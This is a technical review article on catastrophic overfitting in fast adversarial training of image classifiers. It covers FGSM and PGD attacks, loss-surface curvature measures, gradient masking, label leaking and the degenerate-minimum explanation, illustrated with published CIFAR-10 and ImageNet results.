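# Catastrophic overfitting in adversarial training: loss-surface nonlinearity, gradient masking and the phase-transition account

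## Single-step adversarial training and its sudden loss of robustness

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robustness that can occur when engineers train a neural network to resist small malicious changes to its inputs and, to save computing time, generate those changes with a one-step attack. At first the network grows more robust to both the one-step attack and stronger ones. Then, within an epoch or so (one pass through the training data), its accuracy under the stronger attacks falls to about zero, while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises. Two explanations dominate the literature. One is that the loss surface around each input starts out nearly linear and becomes strongly curved. The other is that the network's gradients stop leading the attack to harmful inputs, even though such inputs still exist.

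### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that a classifier gets wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how this can happen in a single linear unit that reads n pixel values with weights of average size m. If an attacker changes every value by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the unit's output shifts by εmn. This shift can be large even when ε is small, because n is large. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, a one-step attack made one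 of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. When they trained the same kind of network partly on such images, the figure fell to 17.9%.

That remedy is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it down as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

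Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. The loss ℓ is large when the network gives the correct label little probability. The condition under the max limits the change in each pixel to the perturbation radius ε. A common choice is 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. For each image, training searches for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most (the inner maximization), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst cases (the outer minimization). If the loss is small even at the true inner maximum, no allowed perturbation can fool the network. A poor inner search removes this guarantee, because training then lowers the loss at points that are not the worst ones.

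The inner maximization also takes up most of the computing time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that finding the optimal perturbation is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient exact method. Each image needs its own search, which must be repeated as training proceeds because every weight update changes the loss. Approximate searches do well in practice. Mądry and colleagues started a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks. But each step of such a search requires a full forward and backward pass through the network to compute the gradient.

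### The attacks and their cost

The cheapest search takes one step. Replace the loss near x by its linear approximation, which is the loss at x plus the inner product of the input gradient with δ. Within the radius, this expression is largest when every pixel moves the full distance ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient. The result is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

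$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta)\big)$$

FGSM solves the inner maximization exactly if the loss is linear within the perturbation radius. Otherwise, it may miss the worst perturbation by a small or large amount.

A variant called FGSM-RS begins from a random start. It draws a random perturbation η, uniform between −ε and ε for each pixel, computes the gradient there, takes a step of size α and clips the result back into the allowed range (the operator Π):

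$$\delta_{\text{FGSM-RS}} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta, y; \theta)\big)\big]$$

Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step and computes a fresh gradient each time:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x+\delta^{t}, y; \theta)\big)\big]$$

PGD-10 takes ten steps, typically of size 2/255 for a perturbation radius of 8/255. Because the steps are small and it recomputes the gradient at each one, PGD can follow a curved loss surface. Evaluators often run 50 steps from each of ten random starts.

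Even a long gradient search can fail on a model that isn't robust, so most recent evaluations add AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled in 2020 and that needs no tuning. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, lists its four components. Two are forms of PGD that set their own step sizes, one of which targets chosen wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square, is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

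We can work out how much compute each kind of training needs by counting gradients. Every weight update needs one gradient, and each step of the attack adds another.

| Training attack | Gradients for the perturbation | Gradients in all, per image and update |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 2 |
| FGSM-RS | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 11 |

Measured times agree with the count. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On their hardware, an epoch took 104.94 seconds with PGD-7 and 25.36 seconds with FGSM-RS, a ratio of 4.1, close to the predicted 4 in the table. More recently, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty fast methods in one codebase. A full training run on CIFAR-10 took 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954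 seconds with PGD. In the same tests, the best single-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly the same as the best multi-step method (50.49%), in well under half its time. One-step training can therefore produce a robust network if robustness does not collapse during training.

### The collapse in one training run

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tracked its accuracy on test images. The method worked for more than twenty epochs. Just before robustness collapsed, the network classified 43.5% of FGSM-perturbed images and 40.1% of PGD-perturbed images correctly. Up to that point, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the single-step attack was nearly as strong as the multi-step one.

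Around epoch 23 the PGD accuracy fell to 0.0%, and the FGSM accuracy jumped to 86.7%.

Random guessing among ten classes would be right a tenth of the time, so an accuracy of 0.0% under PGD means that PGD found a successful perturbation for essentially every test image. The 86.7% accuracy under FGSM is about what such a network scores on unaltered images. A collapsed model that Wong and colleagues trained in much the same way had a clean accuracy of 85.18% and an accuracy of 0.00% under PGD. After the collapse, then, the FGSM perturbation has almost no effect. In the same epoch, the input gradients at neighbouring points within the radius went from nearly parallel to nearly orthogonal.

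Wong and colleagues had named the phenomenon "catastrophic overfitting" earlier that year, because the network had fitted itself to the FGSM examples. While investigating why FGSM training worked for them when so many others had abandoned it, they found that it failed when the attack started from the unperturbed image, when its step was too large, and under some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs. Each time, a reasonably robust network lost all robustness to PGD over an epoch or two. They suggested that earlier attempts at FGSM training may have failed for the same reason. Starting the attack from a random point prevented the collapse in their setting, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion soon showed that this only raises the perturbation radius at which the collapse occurs.

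On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training did about as well as ten-step PGD training for ε up to 6/255, but worse at larger radii. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger radii than FGSM did. Reports differ slightly on how quickly robustness falls to zero. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, describes the fall as taking "a few epochs", while in the 2020 ResNet-18 run it took one.

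### Why the training log shows nothing unusual

A training log normally records loss and accuracy on images perturbed by the training attack, and sometimes accuracy on clean images. These figures hold steady or improve during the collapse, so an engineer can't detect it from the log alone. Pan repeated the classic experiment under the protocol of the 2026 benchmark, with three random seeds, and every run collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 of 100. In one run, PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network continued to resist the FGSM attack and its clean accuracy rose.

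Even a fairly weak multi-step attack on very few images exposes the collapse at once. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy under the attack fell sharply. This preserved a network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but because training ended early, its clean accuracy was only 71.14%, about fourteen points below the collapsed model's. Pan's stricter criterion for a collapse can be applied to the per-epoch record of any run. It requires PGD-10 accuracy on validation images to fall by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

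Tables of final results can also hide the sudden loss of robustness. Pan and Yao average the network's weights during training and keep the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. Their results therefore show plain FGSM training with 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a reader would think it was a mediocre method. In Pan's repeats of that set-up, the unaveraged weights lost their robustness in the first quarter of the run.

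### Robust overfitting is a different failure

Catastrophic overfitting is distinct from what Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called robust overfitting, a slower decline in robustness that also affects multi-step training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they trained networks against PGD for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The robust test error, the share of PGD-perturbed test images that the network gets wrong, reached its low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, even as the robust loss on the training images kept falling. This is overfitting in the usual sense, because the network improves on the training images and gets worse on new ones under the same attack.

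Catastrophic overfitting produces a gap between a model's accuracy under two attacks, and this gap appears on the training images as much as on the test images. A PGD check on a training batch can therefore detect it, whereas no check on training images can detect robust overfitting. The two also occur separately. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM-RS until convergence, the run with a step of 10/255 eventually collapsed. The run with a step of 7/255 did not, but its robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. Similarly, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a regularizer prevented the collapse for as long as 200 epochs, but performance on the test set still declined slightly.

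*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) nevertheless proposes that both robust and catastrophic overfitting arise because the network forgets features that several classes share. After a sudden collapse, the network has lost almost all of these features. The explanation may be right for robust overfitting. For catastrophic overfitting, it is unclear whether losing the features causes the collapse or follows from it, because a network whose training attack has stopped working is in effect training on clean images, which could itself make it lose those features.

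Why does a one-step attack stop working after coming within 5% of PGD's loss for about twenty epochs? And why does it fail so suddenly, when each update changes the weights only a little?

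## Local linearity and the ways to measure its loss

FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the perturbation radius if the loss is linear there. When the attack no longer finds it, the loss must have become nonlinear within the radius, so most explanations of the collapse begin with local linearity, the property that the loss within the radius stays close to its first-order approximation at the image. However, FGSM can remain as strong as before when the loss becomes highly nonlinear, and it can become useless when the nonlinearity barely shows up in common measures.

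### When a single step is exact

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and d for the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 on CIFAR-10. The linear approximation of the loss at a perturbed image is ℓ(x) plus the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so we can maximize this sum one term at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ). Making this choice for every pixel gives the FGSM perturbation, and the linear approximation rises by

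$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle g,\delta\rangle=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|g_i|=\varepsilon G,$$

where G is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its components. The approximation is exact if the gradient is constant within the radius, which is the condition that Andriushchenko and Flammarion give for FGSM to be optimal.

FGSM still finds the worst perturbation when the gradient varies, provided that none of the gradient's components changes sign anywhere within the radius. Moving a pixel in its FGSM direction then never lowers the loss, whatever values the other pixels take. A linear classifier with two classes is an example. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. This loss is curved, but its gradient always points along the same weight vector, so FGSM is exact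 at any radius.

### The second-order term

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, write the loss that FGSM adds as εG + ω, where εG is the linear term and ω collects the higher-order terms. FGSM adds less loss than the linear approximation predicts exactly when ω is negative. Li and Yu then drop ω, arguing that it is negligible because the perturbation is too small to notice. I don't think that is safe to assume here, because a perturbation that is small in each pixel can still have a large Euclidean length. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/255, the FGSM perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has length ε√d, or about 1.74, where d = 3072 is the number of input values.

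The second-order term adds up over pairs of pixels. Write p for the vector of signs of g and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in the input (the Hessian). A move of size s along p changes the loss as follows:

$$\ell(x+sp)\approx \ell(x)+sG+\tfrac12 s^2\kappa,\qquad \kappa=p^{\top}Hp=\sum_{i,j}p_ip_jH_{ij}$$

On CIFAR-10, G is a sum of 3,072 terms and κ is a sum of more than nine million. κ can therefore be large even when each second derivative is tiny, if most of the terms have the same sign. Many tiny pixel changes add up in a linear unit in much the same way.

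FGSM takes s = ε and gains εG + ½ε²κ. If κ is positive, the gain exceeds the linear prediction, and the full step is the best point on its line. If κ is negative, the loss along the line is a downward-opening parabola whose slope, G − s|κ|, reaches zero at s = G/|κ|. If ε is below this value, the loss is still rising where FGSM stops. If ε is above it, the highest loss on the line lies inside the radius and FGSM steps past it. At ε = 2G/|κ| the full step gains nothing, and at larger ε it lowers the loss. *SORA* derives the same best step, G/|κ|, and its proposed method takes the largest permitted step when κ is positive.

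Lin, Yu and Liu observed that in networks trained with single-step attacks, an attack meant to raise the loss on a training image can lower it instead. They call such images "abnormal". In the quadratic approximation, these are the images for which ε exceeds 2G/|κ|. Even at a fixed ε, an image can become abnormal if the negative curvature gets stronger or the gradient gets smaller.

Two invented losses show how much the size of the second-order term matters. Let t be the fraction of the full FGSM step, so that t = 0 is the original image and t = 1 is the FGSM point. The first loss is

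$$L(t)=0.5+2t-2t^2.$$

Its slope at the original image is 2, so the linear prediction for the full step is 2.5. The actual loss there is 0.5, the same as on the unaltered image. Halfway along, it is 1.0. A network that trains on the FGSM point in this case trains on an image no harder than the original, and the harder image at half the distance never enters training. Now shrink the last coefficient:

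$$L(t)=0.5+2t-0.2t^2$$

The linear prediction is again 2.5, but the full step now gives 2.3. The loss is still curved, which makes FGSM's gain a tenth smaller than predicted, but FGSM picks the right point because no smaller step does better.

In the quadratic approximation, FGSM achieves a fraction 1 − ε|κ|/(2G) of its predicted gain. When that fraction falls below one half, the step overshoots the point of highest loss along its direction. This analysis covers only one line through the image, so a multi-step attack may find a higher loss elsewhere within the radius even when the full step is the best point on that line.

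### How a piecewise-linear network gets a curved loss

Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from convolutions and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the space of images into regions within which its class scores are linear functions of the pixels. Normalization layers do not change this once their statistics are fixed. The loss can still be nonlinear for two reasons, which have opposite effects on FGSM.

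One is the cross-entropy on top of the scores. Within a single region, with J for the matrix of the scores' gradients and q for the predicted probabilities, the Hessian of the loss is

$$H=J^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(q)-qq^{\top}\big)J.$$

This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so κ cannot be negative, and the loss along the FGSM step rises at least as fast as the linear approximation predicts. For example, suppose a two-class classifier's margin, the correct class's score minus the other's, falls linearly from 2 to −2 over the full step. The loss starts at 0.13 and the linear approximation predicts 0.60 at the end, but the actual loss there is 2.13. The approximation is poor because the loss curves upward, which also makes the attack stronger.

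Negative curvature must therefore come from the kinks between regions. When a moving image crosses a boundary, at least one ReLU switches on or off and the gradient jumps. If the slope along p falls at the kinks by more than it rises within the regions, the loss bends downwards over the step as a whole, although its second derivative is never negative where it exists. For such a network, κ in the formulas above is best understood as the average change in slope over the step:

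$$\bar\kappa=\frac{\langle p,g'\rangle-G}{\varepsilon}$$

Here g′ is the gradient at the FGSM point. The *SORA* method uses this kind of difference to estimate curvature without computing a Hessian. This adds almost no computation, because training already runs a backward pass on the perturbed image and only has to extend it by one layer, to the input.

The ratio ⟨p, g′⟩/G puts the two thresholds on one scale. It equals 1 when the loss is linear. In the quadratic approximation, it falls below 0 when FGSM steps past the peak and reaches −1 when the full step leaves the loss unchanged. It is −1 for the first invented loss and 0.8 for the second.

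Andriushchenko and Flammarion worked out how switching ReLUs turn the gradient in a very small network, with one convolutional layer and a single filter that reads k separate patches of the image. Let aᵢ be 1 if the filter's ReLU is on at patch i of the original image and 0 if it is off, let bᵢ be the same for a randomly perturbed copy, and let uᵢ be the output weight of that patch. The cosine between the two input gradients is then

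$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2 a_i\;\sum_i u_i^2 b_i}}.$$

The cosine depends on which units are on in each image. For example, suppose 100 patches have equal output weights, with two units on in the original image, fifty on in the perturbed copy, and one on in both. The cosine is 1/√(2 × 50), or 0.1, so the gradients are nearly orthogonal. A filter that amplifies small noise can switch this many units at once. Each region of the network is as linear as before, but the regions have become small compared with the perturbation radius.

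### Four measures of nonlinearity

The most common measure is gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion define as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta\sim U([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

It needs one gradient beyond the one at the original image, and it does not depend on the scale of the loss, which makes it easy to compare across epochs and networks. They also built a regularizer, GradAlign, on it. But because it is a cosine, it leaves out any change in the gradient's length. A lemma in *SORA* makes this exact for a small step of size α in a direction v, if the loss is twice differentiable:

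$$1-\cos\big(g,\,g_{\text{after}}\big)\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\big\|(Hv)_{\perp g}\big\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

The subscript ⊥g denotes the component of Hv perpendicular to the gradient. If curvature only shortens the gradient, the cosine stays at 1 until the gradient reverses.

Gradient alignment compares the gradient at the original image with the gradient at a random point nearby, whereas FGSM moves to a particular corner of the allowed box. In 3,072 dimensions, a uniformly random perturbation is typically 58% as long as the FGSM perturbation and almost at right angles to it, so its component along the FGSM direction is typically only about 1% of the full step. *SORA* introduces PertAlign, which compares the gradients at the two ends of the attack step, and uses it as an early warning of catastrophic overfitting.

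The linearization error measures the loss itself:

$$\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\langle\delta,\nabla_x\ell(x)\rangle\big|$$

Li and Yu evaluate the linearization error at the FGSM perturbation, where it equals ½ε²|κ| in the quadratic approximation. The absolute value discards the sign of the curvature, so the error is the same whether the loss is above or below its linear prediction. The error has the units of the loss, so an error of 1 may be serious for one image and minor for another, depending on εG. It also describes only the chosen δ, so it can be zero even if the loss departs from the linear prediction on the way to δ.

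Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this error on 512 CIFAR-10 test images, for one ResNet-18 with ordinary training and one trained with PGD. They started from perturbations that move every pixel by 8/255, then restored growing fractions of the pixels to their original values. This reduces the perturbation's Euclidean length but not its largest pixel change. The error depended strongly on this length and was much higher for FGSM perturbations than for perturbations with random signs. One possible reason is that the terms for different pairs of pixels in the sum for κ tend to cancel when the signs are random, but may add up when the signs come from the gradient.

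Li and Yu propose a bound on the linearization error based on the size of the gradient. For an FGSM perturbation, the bound is 2εG. However, their proof replaces the true change in loss with εG, which assumes that the error is already negligible. A loss of 0.5 + 2t + 5t² along the step breaks the bound, because the error at the full step (t = 1) is 5 and the bound is 4. The error can still be useful to measure or penalize, but a small gradient does not guarantee a small error.

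Researchers also measure curvature by the largest eigenvalue of H, the greatest second derivative in any unit direction. If every eigenvalue is small in absolute value, the gradient cannot turn much in the neighbourhood where the quadratic approximation holds. *SORA* includes such a bound for small steps along the gradient. A large eigenvalue is much less informative, because its direction may be unrelated to the FGSM step. The largest eigenvalue is also usually positive, whereas FGSM oversteps only when the curvature along p is negative. In a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, negative curvature comes only from the kinks, which the Hessian at the image does not capture.

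The last measure is the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of the same image. It tests most directly whether the one-step attack finds what the multi-step attack finds, but it requires a full PGD run. If both perturbations move every pixel by ε, the cosine is 1 − 2f, where f is the fraction of pixels that they move in opposite directions, so a cosine of 0 means that they move half the pixels in opposite directions. Every pixel then counts equally, even one whose gradient is so close to zero that its direction hardly affects the loss. Two perturbations can also point in different directions and increase the loss equally. A low cosine is therefore stronger evidence of a failed attack if the PGD loss is also well above the FGSM loss.

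### Losses on which the measures disagree

To compare the measures, we extend the invented losses from a line to the whole set of allowed perturbations. We define t = ⟨p, δ⟩/(εd), with the signs p fixed at the original image, and let the loss depend on the perturbation only through t, which is again 1 at the FGSM point. Unlike cross-entropy, the two formulas become negative for some perturbations, but neither the attacks nor typical random points reach these. The third row of the table is the two-class linear classifier whose margin falls from 2 to −2.

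| Loss as a function of t | Linearization error at the FGSM point | Loss at the FGSM point | Highest loss within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 2t − 2t² | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 + 2t − 0.2t² | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Two-class linear classifier | 1.52 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Gradient alignment is effectively 1 in all three rows. In the first row, the gradient reverses only when t exceeds one half, and t is about 0.01 at a typical random point. Gradient alignment therefore indicates perfect linearity even though FGSM gains nothing on this loss. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations also misses the nonlinearity. If PGD starts from the original image with steps of 2/255, it reaches the peak in two steps and stays there. Its perturbation is half the size of the FGSM perturbation and points in the same direction, so the cosine is 1.

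The linearization error is high in the first row, where FGSM fails, but it is nearly as high in the third, where FGSM is exact. The largest eigenvalue is also a poor measure for the first loss, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is negative, so the largest is 0. The negative eigenvalue has an absolute value of only about 1.3 at ε = 8/255, with pixels between 0 and 1, but this is enough to cancel the whole gain because the FGSM perturbation is so long.

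Gradient alignment can also fall without making FGSM less effective. If the loss curves downwards only in directions perpendicular to the FGSM step, random noise changes the gradient's direction, sometimes sharply, but the full FGSM step is still the best perturbation.

High alignment also does not mean that a network is robust. A linear classifier has an alignment of 1 even if an attacker can easily fool it. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, reports a similar result for a related measure, the cosine between gradients at successive PGD steps. Durgule trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, using 20-step PGD at two radii. The cosines were similar in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. This is weak evidence about the collapse itself, because the experiments used one small architecture,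 an easy dataset and multi-step training.

In practice, the measures agree more often than these constructed cases suggest. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a very high correlation between gradient alignment and the FGSM–PGD cosine throughout their experiments, in both a four-filter network and a ResNet-18. This is why they used a random point in GradAlign, which avoids running PGD. But the correlation is a property of the networks that training produces, so changing the training method may change it.

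## Gradient masking and the incentive to weaken the training attack

An attack can miss harmful perturbations within the radius because the model's gradients do not lead to them. This is usually called gradient masking. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its output changes only in jumps, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Yet perturbations that fool a smoothed version of the classifier often also fool the original.

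### From a flaw in defences to a by-product of training

Papernot and colleagues detected masking with transfer attacks. The attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the target, computes perturbations on the substitute and applies them to the target. The target's own gradients should give the stronger attack, so masking is likely if the substitute's gradients work better. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with FGSM at a radius of 0.15 (on a pixel range of 0 to 1) and attacked it at 0.3. Perturbations from the network's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while transferred ones fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained at a radius of 0.3, both kinds of perturbation succeeded on fewer than 2% of images. They concluded that training on larger perturbations avoids masking. However, both attacks took a single step, so the test could not show whether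 a multi-step attack would have succeeded.

Later that year, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported such a failure on ImageNet, a large photographic dataset. They trained an Inception v3 network with a one-step attack called Step-LL, which moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At ε = 8/255, the network classified 74.5% of Step-LL images correctly, close to its accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy was 3.0% under the multi-step version of the same attack, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training.

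Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined that network and attributed the failure to gradient masking. They compared it with an ordinary Inception v3 at a radius of 16/256:

| Measurement | Ordinary network | Network trained with Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio (loss under Step-LL relative to a multi-step attack) | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
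| Average gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under Step-LL after a random step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Error under two-step attack | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The attack failed because the adversarially trained network's gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, even though they were larger than the ordinary network's. A random step followed by one gradient step fooled the network more often than two gradient steps did. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that it curved sharply close to them.

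In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguished masking that a network learns during training from masking that its designers build in, and called the second kind obfuscated gradients. Designers can produce it with operations that have no usable derivative, randomness at test time, or computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. Seven of nine defences published at one 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. The other two defences used adversarial training. Catastrophic overfitting belongs with learned masking, since FGSM training can produce it in a network whose architecture does not hinder gradient attacks.

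Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs, but these suit defences that defeat multi-step attacks. One sign is that one-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks, but a collapsed network shows the reverse. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) also argues that the list is not a conclusive test. A simpler criterion from *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) works better here: switching to a stronger attack should not greatly reduce a truly robust model's accuracy.

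### Masking without curvature, and curvature without masking

A network can mask its gradients by saturating its outputs, even when the loss has no curvature near the image. For example, the two-class linear classifier from the previous section has a margin that falls from 2 to −2 over the full FGSM step. Multiplying its scores by 100 changes no predicted labels, so every adversarial example remains. But the margin at the original image is now 200, which gives the wrong class a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, and single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. PGD also fails, because the computed gradient is zero at nearby points too. The loss bends only around the middle of the step, where the predicted label changes. An attacker can still succeed in one step by following the gradient of the score difference instead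 of the loss.

Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network on another network's softened outputs, may have worked in a similar way. Papernot and colleagues suggested that it shrinks the gradients near the training images. The FGSM examples they computed on the distilled network failed to fool it, but those they computed on a substitute network succeeded.

Conversely, a multi-step attack can succeed even when the loss is curved. On the invented loss 0.5 + 2t − 2t², FGSM gains nothing while PGD reaches the peak, although both use gradients of the same loss. Whether masking occurs therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, whereas curvature depends only on the loss.

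Some definitions of gradient masking explicitly include curvature. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts gradients that are small, misdirected or noisy, as well as those with a poorly conditioned Hessian. Under this definition, strong curvature is one way to mask a gradient, so the two standard explanations of the collapse can both be true, although neither explains why the curvature arises.

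### Label leaking

Label leaking is another way for a network to score well under FGSM without being robust. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM images could classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and they proposed that the network learns to recognize this information. They define an image's label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack uses the true label and incorrectly when it does not. The effect disappeared when they used multi-step attacks or attacks that do not use the true label.

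Leaking requires a perturbation that helps the network find the right answer, while masking requires only one that does little harm. Step-LL never uses the true label, so leaking cannot easily explain why the ImageNet network trained with it still failed under a multi-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues also found that an Inception v4 without adversarial training misclassified 39.2% of images when the perturbations came from an ordinary Inception v3, but 31.1% when they came from the adversarially trained one. If the trained network had only learned to recognize strong perturbations, they should have remained strong against the ordinary Inception v4.

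In practice the two can be hard to separate. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on perturbed images than on clean ones even when the attack does not use true labels. It proposes that this happens because a step along the gradient can lower the loss in such networks. Images whose loss falls this way would be the "abnormal" images of Lin, Yu and Liu, which need no hidden code in the perturbation. A collapse can also occur without higher accuracy on perturbed images. One collapsed network in Li and Yu's experiments scored 88.6% on clean images and 78.4% under FGSM.

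### The argument for a degenerate solution

Tramèr and colleagues argued that the masking follows from the way single-step training replaces the inner maximization. For given weights θ, let F(θ) be the average loss at the FGSM points, W(θ) the average worst loss within the radius, and Γ(θ) the amount by which FGSM falls short of it. Then

$$F(\theta)=W(\theta)-\Gamma(\theta),\qquad \Gamma(\theta)\ge 0.$$

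Training minimizes F, but its purpose is to minimize W. Tramèr and colleagues argued that, for sufficiently expressive networks, F has at least two very different global minima. In one, the network is robust and W is close to zero. In the other, which they called degenerate, F is close to zero but W is large because Γ is large. They compared the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

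To get from the existence of a degenerate minimum to an explanation of the collapse, the argument needs five premises:

1. Training evaluates the loss only at the FGSM points.
2. Those points depend on the weights.
3. The training loss can therefore fall because the network becomes robust or because the attack becomes weak.
4. Training can weaken the attack more easily than it can make the network robust.
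5. Once the attack is weak, training no longer supplies effective adversarial examples, so nothing restores robustness.

What a network learns at the FGSM points can carry over to the rest of the allowed perturbations, even though plain FGSM training evaluates the loss at only one point per image in each update. (The ImageNet experiments also included clean images, but these supply no adversarial examples.) In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 run, the network became robust to PGD without training on any PGD examples and stayed robust for more than twenty epochs.

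Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the training attack's dependence on the network's weights matters by removing part of that dependence. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training cannot affect the strength of those perturbations. The approximation ratio was 7% when all the perturbations came from the network itself, 13% when one third did, and 18% when one quarter did, which is close to the ordinary network's 19%. This is good evidence that the dependence matters, but the one-quarter run also used the most source networks, so the variety of perturbations may have contributed.

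Ensemble training reduced masking but did not make the networks robust. Γ shrank, while W remained large. The networks resisted transferred attacks better, but multi-step attacks on their own gradients fooled them about as often as before.

By the equation above, the loss can fall in either way, and both happened in the ResNet-18 run. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD first rose together. Then, in the collapse, FGSM accuracy doubled while PGD accuracy fell to zero.

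It is harder to establish that weakening the attack is the easier option. The jump in FGSM accuracy suggests that the degenerate solution has a much lower training loss than the robust solution the same network had found. A network that no longer has to resist perturbations can also classify clean images better. In Li and Yu's comparison, the collapsed network reached 88.6% clean accuracy, compared with 78.0% for a PGD-trained one. But a lower minimum is not necessarily easier to reach. If this one were, training should not first spend twenty epochs improving real robustness. Something must change during those epochs to make the degenerate solution reachable, and the existence of two minima does not explain what changes.

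The last premise fits the observed figures well, since a collapsed network is in effect training on clean images. This explains why the network stays non-robust but cannot explain how it lost its robustness.

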